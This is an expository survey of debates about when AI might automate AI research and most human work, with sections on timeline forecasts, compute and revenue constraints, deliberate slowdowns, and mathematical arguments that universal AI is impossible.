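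METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They use the term for the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

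They used several methods, most of which point to 2027 and the slowest to mid-2028. The methods draw heavily on METR's estimate and on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 80% guess is badly wrong, several of them will be wrong too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also takes the METR report seriously, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

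### How *AI 2027* has fared

*Checking in on AI-2027* reported that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, though these were the easiest predictions to check. A year later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged that AI was advancing at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. They thought the scenario had been roughly right about how far China's best models would trail. It had wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and it had overestimated how well American companies would protect their models from theft.

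Critics object to averaging such different things. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one critic pointed out that an earlier overall score of 65% came mostly from benchmarks and data centres. By the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up in AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted, although revenue was at 80% and later overtook the prediction. The objection is serious because the scenario's later events depend on that speed-up. After METR's report, the forecasters put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change must be real, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody could measure the speed-up well.

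### From AI research to everything else

Even if AI takes over AI research, the effect on other work depends on how far the new ability spreads. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI all day at work and sees no sign of approaching superintelligence. Patel largely agrees about the present. He says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, so a narrow system could still be excellent at improving AI. He expects such systems to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at basically everything.

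Another critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part is deciding what to measure. Researchers have to turn a vague goal into a score that can't be raised without meeting the goal, and find data to train on. Patel answers that good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements made for one task tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. On data, he cites a study he commissioned, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields.

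His reply on data is stronger than his reply on measurement. Predicting text well is useful, but a company can't judge from that whether its model is a good teacher or a careful nurse. METR's staff also rejected every test that models designed for them, and designing good tests is the skill Wu had in mind.

There is also a dispute about whether the cycle would keep itself going. Suppose each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce k further units. The total is 1 + k + k² + …, which is finite if k is below 1. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September that the cycle would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means a k of 0.1 to 0.2 in this simple model. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of Naam's arguments was that overall progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's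 report has since weakened that argument. His point about diminishing returns still holds, because each further advance may need much more computing power and money.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues mathematically that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if each cycle of improvement gets rapidly shorter, with its length approaching zero. That is hard to achieve because training runs and building chip factories take time. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and a universal system by 2050 would not require an intelligence explosion.

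The argument is weakest on physical work. According to Transformer, optimists expect automated research to produce a method that learns as efficiently as people do, so that AI can learn a new field from mostly artificial data and a little real-world data. Artificial data already works well in mathematics and programming. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but a robot can't repair real pipes millions of times in an afternoon. Simulation may help, and better learning methods would help more, but nobody has yet shown that automated AI research will produce such methods.

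Languages with little written text pose a similar problem. A model that works poorly in a language can't write reliable training material in it, and a speaker of the language has to check what it produces. Even if the AI Futures Project's forecast of fully automated white-collar work came true in 2027, that wouldn't settle either question.

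## The view that it will take a decade or more, or new methods

People who expect a longer wait generally hold one of two views. Some accept that present methods could eventually do nearly all work, but expect delays from shortages of computing power, data or money, or from slow adoption by employers. Others think language models lack some essential ability, so researchers will have to invent new methods. Evidence against one view may not affect the other. For example, a boom in data centres eases a shortage of computing power, but it doesn't show researchers how to build a missing ability.

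People who expect a longer wait can still expect a universal system by 2050. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and probably the best-known defender of long timelines, gives 2040 as his median forecast for full automation, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

### Erdil's argument from revenue and computing power

Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that there is no trend anyone can simply extend to full automation, so he used revenue as a substitute. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for jobs that people can do from home. He calculated that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that figure in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate.

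He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then growth became about ten times slower. His preferred forecast has the growth rate falling by about 30% with each doubling, which makes a large difference. Nvidia's revenue in early 2025 was running at about $156 billion a year, seven doublings short of $20 trillion. If every doubling takes a year, the wait is seven years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, the wait is:

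1 + 1/0.7 + (1/0.7)² + … + (1/0.7)⁶ ≈ 26 years

Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

A much earlier date would require AI to speed up its own development very quickly. Erdil doubts that a "software-only singularity", in which AI does this on a fixed stock of chips, is possible. Researchers have to test their ideas, and many improvements work only in large models, so a huge number of AI systems doing research would soon be waiting for the same chips. He expects explosive growth eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy and can help produce more chips and data.

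Erdil also expects AI's speed advantage to shrink as it takes on harder work. This follows from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things evolution made easy for people are hard for computers. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but Erdil put the advantage at less than tenfold for multi-step online research.

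Events since then have weakened parts of this argument. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by May 2026, according to Dr. Web's *Karpathy zu Anthropic* (2026). One company can grow at its rivals' expense, but growth this fast doesn't fit an early slowdown. Lifland and colleagues also use revenue in their forecasts and get much earlier dates, partly because they are predicting an automated coder, which is much easier to achieve than replacing every remote worker. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed also counts against Erdil, but it doesn't refute him, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing at the same time and he was asking what would happen if that growth stopped.

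Erdil has repeatedly moved his forecast earlier. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, his median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063. By April 2025 his median for remote work was about 2045, and he now gives 2040 for full automation. These milestones differ slightly, but his forecast has moved by more than 20 years in three years, which is a reason to suspect that 2040 is still somewhat late.

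### Slow adoption

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to change most work, even if the models improve quickly. Narayanan explained why in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which he published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

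Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, and early users work out how to use the products. Organisations then restructure around the technology, which takes by far the longest. He thinks the last stage has barely begun even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early.

Narayanan's main example is the electric factory. In steam-powered factories, one huge engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric generator and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan expects companies that treat AI as a "drop-in replacement" for employees to be disappointed in the same way.

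This claim is about the use of AI, so it could be true even if someone built a universal system in 2030. If AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the reorganisation will finish in about 2062, which is still within the next several decades.

People with short timelines can reply that AI research speeds up as long as a few AI companies adopt AI quickly, even if other employers don't. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a similar divide in October 2026. In his account, a few thousand people have agents that do years of work in weeks, while most professionals see "only a modest uplift", according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years*. Narayanan himself takes recursive self-improvement seriously as an exception, but he doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone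 out of work.

### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the missing piece is a model of the physical world. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds such "world models". A language model predicts the next token. LeCun wants a system that watches video and predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next, ignoring details such as the movement of every leaf. It could then plan by imagining the results of several actions and choosing the best. (He also denies that general intelligence exists at all, but that is a separate objection.)

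He compares text with what a child sees to show how little text contains. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, that comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a very large language model. The comparison is not decisive, because most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and blind children also learn to reason and find their way around. Developers can also train transformers on video and sound, so a lack of visual data is not necessarily a reason to abandon them.

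LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has an independent chance e of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of avoiding this. If e is one in a thousand, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would succeed. This argument is much weaker now that models complete tasks that take people many hours, which would be very hard to explain if they couldn't notice and correct their mistakes. His case is stronger for physical work, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.

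Fortune (2025) reported that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had called language models a "dead end". He wants machines that learn from their own experience, as an animal does throughout its life by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A language model first learns to imitate what people have written, and its parameters normally stop changing when developers release it.

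Karpathy answered him in October 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, so its ability to run must come from evolution rather than experience. Developers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy sees pretraining as a crude but practical substitute that gives a model a starting point for learning by trial and error. Patel, the interviewer, objected that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes of information, far too little to describe every connection in the brain, so evolution must mostly have supplied a way of learning, while pretraining supplies a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, and that models might do better if researchers could remove much of the knowledge and keep the ability to solve problems.

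Developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning on top of language models, which is partly what Sutton wanted. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this was itself a sign of how much was missing. Companies were paying for practice environments to teach models one skill after another, such as using Excel. Patel thought this would be pointless if a system that could learn on the job, as people do, were close. He has since become much more optimistic.

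Karpathy's well-known estimate of a decade relied heavily on intuition. He was estimating when a company could hire an AI agent like an employee or an intern. Agents in 2025 couldn't use a computer well or remember what someone had told them, and he thought fixing these problems would take about ten years. When Patel asked why not one year or fifty, Karpathy said it "just feels like a decade to me", citing his 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

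*Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and might be ten times more powerful if he used the new tools properly. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to build a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*. This doesn't directly overturn his estimate that agents able to do an employee's job would take ten years. He was already using agents every day in October 2025, and although their programming impressed him in December, an employee needs other skills too.

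Someone can believe that current AI is missing something important and still expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems in April 2026, yet by October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In January he had said five to ten years, using a definition that included physical skill and creativity on the level of Picasso or Mozart. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, prefers Hassabis's January view and rules out AGI this decade. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once AI has taken over AI research, though people still supply most of the new ideas there.

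### The AAAI survey and the results since

Doubts like LeCun's were once the majority view. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports these figures, but its headline is out of date because Kokotajlo now expects AI research to be fully automated much sooner.

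The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Since it came out, models have started to complete work that takes people days, and AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly all of them had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In March 2025, Todd had argued that four methods would continue to work through 2028, and so far all four have: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing when the model is used, and better software around the model.

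This counts against researchers who expected scaling to run out quickly. It doesn't prove the majority wrong, because they were asked about AGI, and a method can improve for years without reaching it. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, concedes that the current approach may reach its limits before 2030, according to Exame's *Por que a AGI pode não chegar como ‘momento ChatGPT’* (2026).

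### The November 2026 debate

Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their disagreement on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. They agreed on more than Patel had expected, and differed mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel summarised Erdil's figure as around 20%, but Erdil himself said "10-20%" over the next three years.

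Erdil conceded a lot with this figure, because in 2025 he had given about a 10% chance that progress would speed up tenfold, without many more chips, within the next *decade*. Both men also thought that the gap between their estimates mattered less than society's lack of an adequate plan for either outcome.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what happens after AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of that research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil thinks nobody has enough evidence to be confident that this acceleration could continue through many rounds of improvement with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data.

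Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence in 2027. Erdil predicts that AIs that year will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Erdil's predictions are easy to check, but we wouldn't learn much about who is right if they came true, since Kokotajlo would presumably expect the same. We would learn more if they failed. If robots still fold laundry slowly at the end of 2027, even Erdil will have been too optimistic about physical work, and the strong version of a universal system will look further away.

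### Chips, electricity and money

Erdil also estimated when the world will have enough computing power for AI to replace human work. He assumed that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹, as many as four million brains. He expected computing power to overtake that of all human brains within about 20 years if the world eventually spent $10 trillion a year on it.

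Global AI computing capacity has been growing faster than that, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI data cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Going from four million brains to eight billion takes 11 doublings, so at that rate AI would reach eight billion in mid-2031.

Computing is unlikely to keep growing at that rate, because most of the growth comes from spending. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, annual spending would have to rise from about $100 billion in 2024 to about $34 trillion, roughly a third of everything the world produces, to reach eight billion brains by 2031. Electricity is also an obstacle. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and draws about 700 watts, so eight billion of them would need 5.6 terawatts. The world's power stations generate about 3.5 terawatts on average. Chips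 would have to become around ten times as efficient to need only a sixth of that supply.

However, AI may need much less computing power than this, because remote workers are a minority of the world's people. If replacing them took a tenth as much, the date would move to mid-2029 at the current rate, and the annual cost would fall to about $6 trillion. Companies would also use scarce chips for the most valuable work first. Erdil accepts that this could eventually make AI more productive than people for the same computing power, but in 2025 he saw no sign of it. The industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent, close to the average person's share of world output. The estimate of the brain's computing power is also very uncertain, and a tenfold error in either direction would move these dates by about two years.

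Forecasters with short timelines accept some of these limits. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, but they think AI's own contribution to research can outweigh this. If it can't, progress could be much slower in the decade after the late 2020s, which is roughly what Erdil's median implies.

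### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies and governments could also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", hoping to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical abilities, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

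On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company did this mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

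Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive, although six weeks is a long time in a race between companies that are often only a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the median postponement in the AI Futures Project's model is only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so most of the work that leads to better models continued.

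The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every new model and the delays would add up. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures come from a model that already assumes very fast progress, so they are of little use for estimating the delays if Erdil is right.

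None of these measures would affect whether a universal system exists by 2050, though a long international agreement might. Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China, because it thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead will last. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is much more limited than an agreement to stop building more capable systems.

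## The view that universality is impossible or the wrong aim

Some critics argue that no system could ever be universal, or that many specialised systems would serve people better than a universal one. Several of the impossibility arguments contain sound mathematics, but the limits they establish apply to tasks much harder than doing human work in human languages.

### Bar-Hillel and the universal encyclopedia

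*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) argued that machines without human help could not translate as well as qualified people. In its example, a boy named John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator usually needs a different word for each. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out, as every reader does, that this pen is the enclosure.

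Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested that a computer could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know things the text leaves out, such as that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. When his colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People also infer facts they have never stored. Anyone who knows a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, ten, and so on without end. Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

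His conclusion rested on two premises: that good translation requires knowledge of the world, and that people have no practical way to supply it. Web-trained models overturned only the premise about supply. Nobody typed in the sizes of pens. Models picked up such facts, and much of the ability to reason from them, by learning to predict ordinary writing. Bar-Hillel had little faith in this route. His longer report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics". (The pen sentence itself is no longer a good test, because so many people have quoted it that models have probably read the answer.)

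One of his more modest claims has held up better. He accepted that whole scientific articles might contain no sentence like this one, but he argued that as long as such sentences turn up occasionally, someone has to check every translation. He also warned that the last 20% of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80%. The strong version of universal AI needs that last 20%, because it has to work without a person checking. In languages with little text, encyclopedic knowledge is no longer the main difficulty, since a model can learn about playpens from English, but it still has to learn the language.

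### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a result that people often cite against general-purpose learning. For yes-or-no questions, the result is that every learning method gets 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible problems (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

Suppose two programs have each learned that two brown mushrooms are edible, and must now classify two more. One follows the pattern and classifies both as edible. The other, for no good reason, classifies the third as edible and the fourth as poisonous.

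| The truth about mushrooms 3 and 4 | Score for "edible, edible" | Score for "edible, poisonous" |
|---|---|---|
| Edible, edible | 100% | 50% |
| Edible, poisonous | 50% | 100% |
| Poisonous, edible | 50% | 0% |
| Poisonous, poisonous | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Any other pair of answers also averages 50%. The average stays the same with more mushrooms, because each unseen mushroom is edible in exactly half of the possible labellings.

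If all labellings were equally likely, experience would be useless, and people would do no better than machines. Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems are not spread evenly over the possible ones. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs some data. A short program can print a trillion zeros, but a random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. The chance that a random string can be compressed by even 100 bits is less than one in 10²⁹. Real data compress easily, so they are very unlike the random data that dominate Wolpert's average.

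Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, even on kinds of data they were not designed for. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images. Networks built for photographs learned from these images well enough for the researchers to prove that most of the performance would carry over to new cases. Even untrained language models, whose parameters are random, were biased toward simple sequences.

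This answer is convincing for learning methods, but it doesn't fully settle the question of a universal system, because one kind of network can learn many tasks in separate training runs without a single trained network being good at all of them. The evidence about single trained networks comes from language models.

### Legg and Hutter's ideal

"Universal" also has an exact mathematical meaning. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a formula:

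Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment, in bits, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

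Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

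Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute K in every case. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those may run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Nobody can build AIXI either, because it also depends on K. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to develop a practical test that approximates the score. Legg and Hutter had always presented the formula as a definition and not a test, so its being impossible to compute doesn't rule out machines that come closer and closer to the ideal.

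The ideal also differs from what most people want from universal AI. Any program describing Swahili or the running of a hospital would need many thousands of bits, so being good at either would add almost nothing to the score. The score's weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that principle as a basis for measuring intelligence.

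*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the theory of computation to argue that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The same limit applies to almost any interesting fact about what programs do, including whether they will ever print "hello", yet engineers still test individual programs successfully. The paper also argues that a claim of generality is undefined until someone specifies the tasks and the resources. This is a reasonable requirement, and the definition of the strong version of universal AI largely meets it, at least for the tasks.

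### A proof that learning from people is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a claim that directly concerns the next few decades. They say they have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable, so that any system built in that period will be a "decoy" at best.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect examples of situations and what people did in them, with no errors in the data, and can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies:

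P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be small and can shrink as n grows, but not too fast. If a person might choose either of two behaviours out of ten possible ones, a program that acts at random is right 20% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. Her method is also allowed to fail on most attempts.

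The proof links her task to an artificial puzzle, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program can predict every answer or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing. The solver must say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this puzzle is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a reasonable time as the questions get longer, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.

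Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the puzzle's examples as if they were situations and behaviours, test the program it produced on fresh examples, repeat this many times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it didn't, a perfect program would almost certainly not exist. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist.

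Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof's weak point is the step that replaces human behaviour with the puzzle's examples. Those examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. Ingenia's method only had to learn human behaviour, so it could fail on the puzzle without contradiction. The proof therefore applies to a method that could learn any such pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are unlearnable in practice.

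Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels on the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. Every step still goes through, even though neural networks have been classifying those photographs successfully since 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Someone could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains unlearnable patterns, but they would need to find them in behaviour that matters and define "human-like" precisely. A person can encrypt a message with a secret key, for example, and no observer could learn to predict the result, but few people would call an AI less than human for failing to guess it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

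Language models provide fairly good evidence that much human behaviour is predictable. Writing is human behaviour, and models guess the next word a person wrote far more often than chance would allow. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI looks human only in undemanding tests, and that its errors multiply as situations become more complex. No finite number of successes could refute a theorem about unlimited growth in complexity. But the complexity of any job is also finite, and in a few years models have gone from completing tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take many hours. A universal system also has to do the work well, which is different from imitating how people do it.

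### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument of their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They think the mind is entirely physical, but argue that people and their surroundings form a "complex system", which keeps evolving, constantly exchanges energy with its environment and never settles into a fixed set of possible states. Computers can only run mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith believe mathematics can only partly model such systems.

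The formal argument depends on ergodicity. If a process is ergodic, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble in which a player's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40% each round, with equal probability. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. A typical player loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. For a player who starts with $100, the average outcome after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical outcome is about 50 cents.

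Machine learning depends on a model's training data resembling the situations in which people use it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations that differ from the past, so a good score on old data doesn't guarantee good performance on new situations. They also reject two common replies. The first is that, by a known theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They point out, correctly, that this doesn't show that training will find the right network. The second is that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. They answer that someone would first have to measure the state of about 10²⁶ particles, which is also correct, but AI companies aren't trying to simulate brains particle by particle.

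The argument's main weakness is the step from "no guarantee" to "impossible". People also learn from the past, and have no guarantee that the future will resemble it. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation, which they say the brain can do. They think no machine could have this ability because nobody can model the brain, but developers have built systems that translate well without modelling a translator's brain. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that useful partial models of complex systems exist, including language models. The disagreement is then about how good a partial model can become, which mathematics alone can't answer.

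Landgrebe and Smith distrust the usual ways of measuring what AI models can do. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after checking 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory. Memorised solutions make models look better than they are, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes models look worse. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests don't prove their case, but they predict that better ones will, because models will fail on any sequence of tokens that was missing from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. Almost every long prompt is a new sequence, and Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that models still score, though less well, on tests designed to exclude memorised answers.

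Their position is more plausible for practical skills that people use but cannot describe. They say that no suitable training data for these skills could ever exist. That is probably too strong, since cameras and sensors can record what skilled workers do, but such data are much scarcer than text.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

LeCun objects to the idea of general intelligence itself. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him saying in a Paris talk that human intelligence is "quite specialized" and that AGI is therefore "kind of a misnomer". The Decoder reported that in December 2025 he called general intelligence "complete BS" and that Hassabis replied publicly.

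Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every computable environment, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains "extremely general" in that sense. Elon Musk agreed with him.

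*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can learn only a minute fraction of possible tasks because their time, memory and attention are limited. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of thirty yes-or-no facts has to cover about a billion combinations. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one would be to memorise about a billion answers. The paper argues that people overlook these limits because they judge themselves by human standards. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess compared with other people but poor compared with ordinary chess software.

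LeCun is right that people are not universal in the mathematical sense, but this has little bearing on the strong version of universal AI. Nobody needs a machine that can learn patternless rules, and a system that could do nearly all human work in nearly all human languages would qualify even if it failed at everything else. The two men disagree more about the word "general" than about existing AI. According to Fortune, both said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

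### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new.

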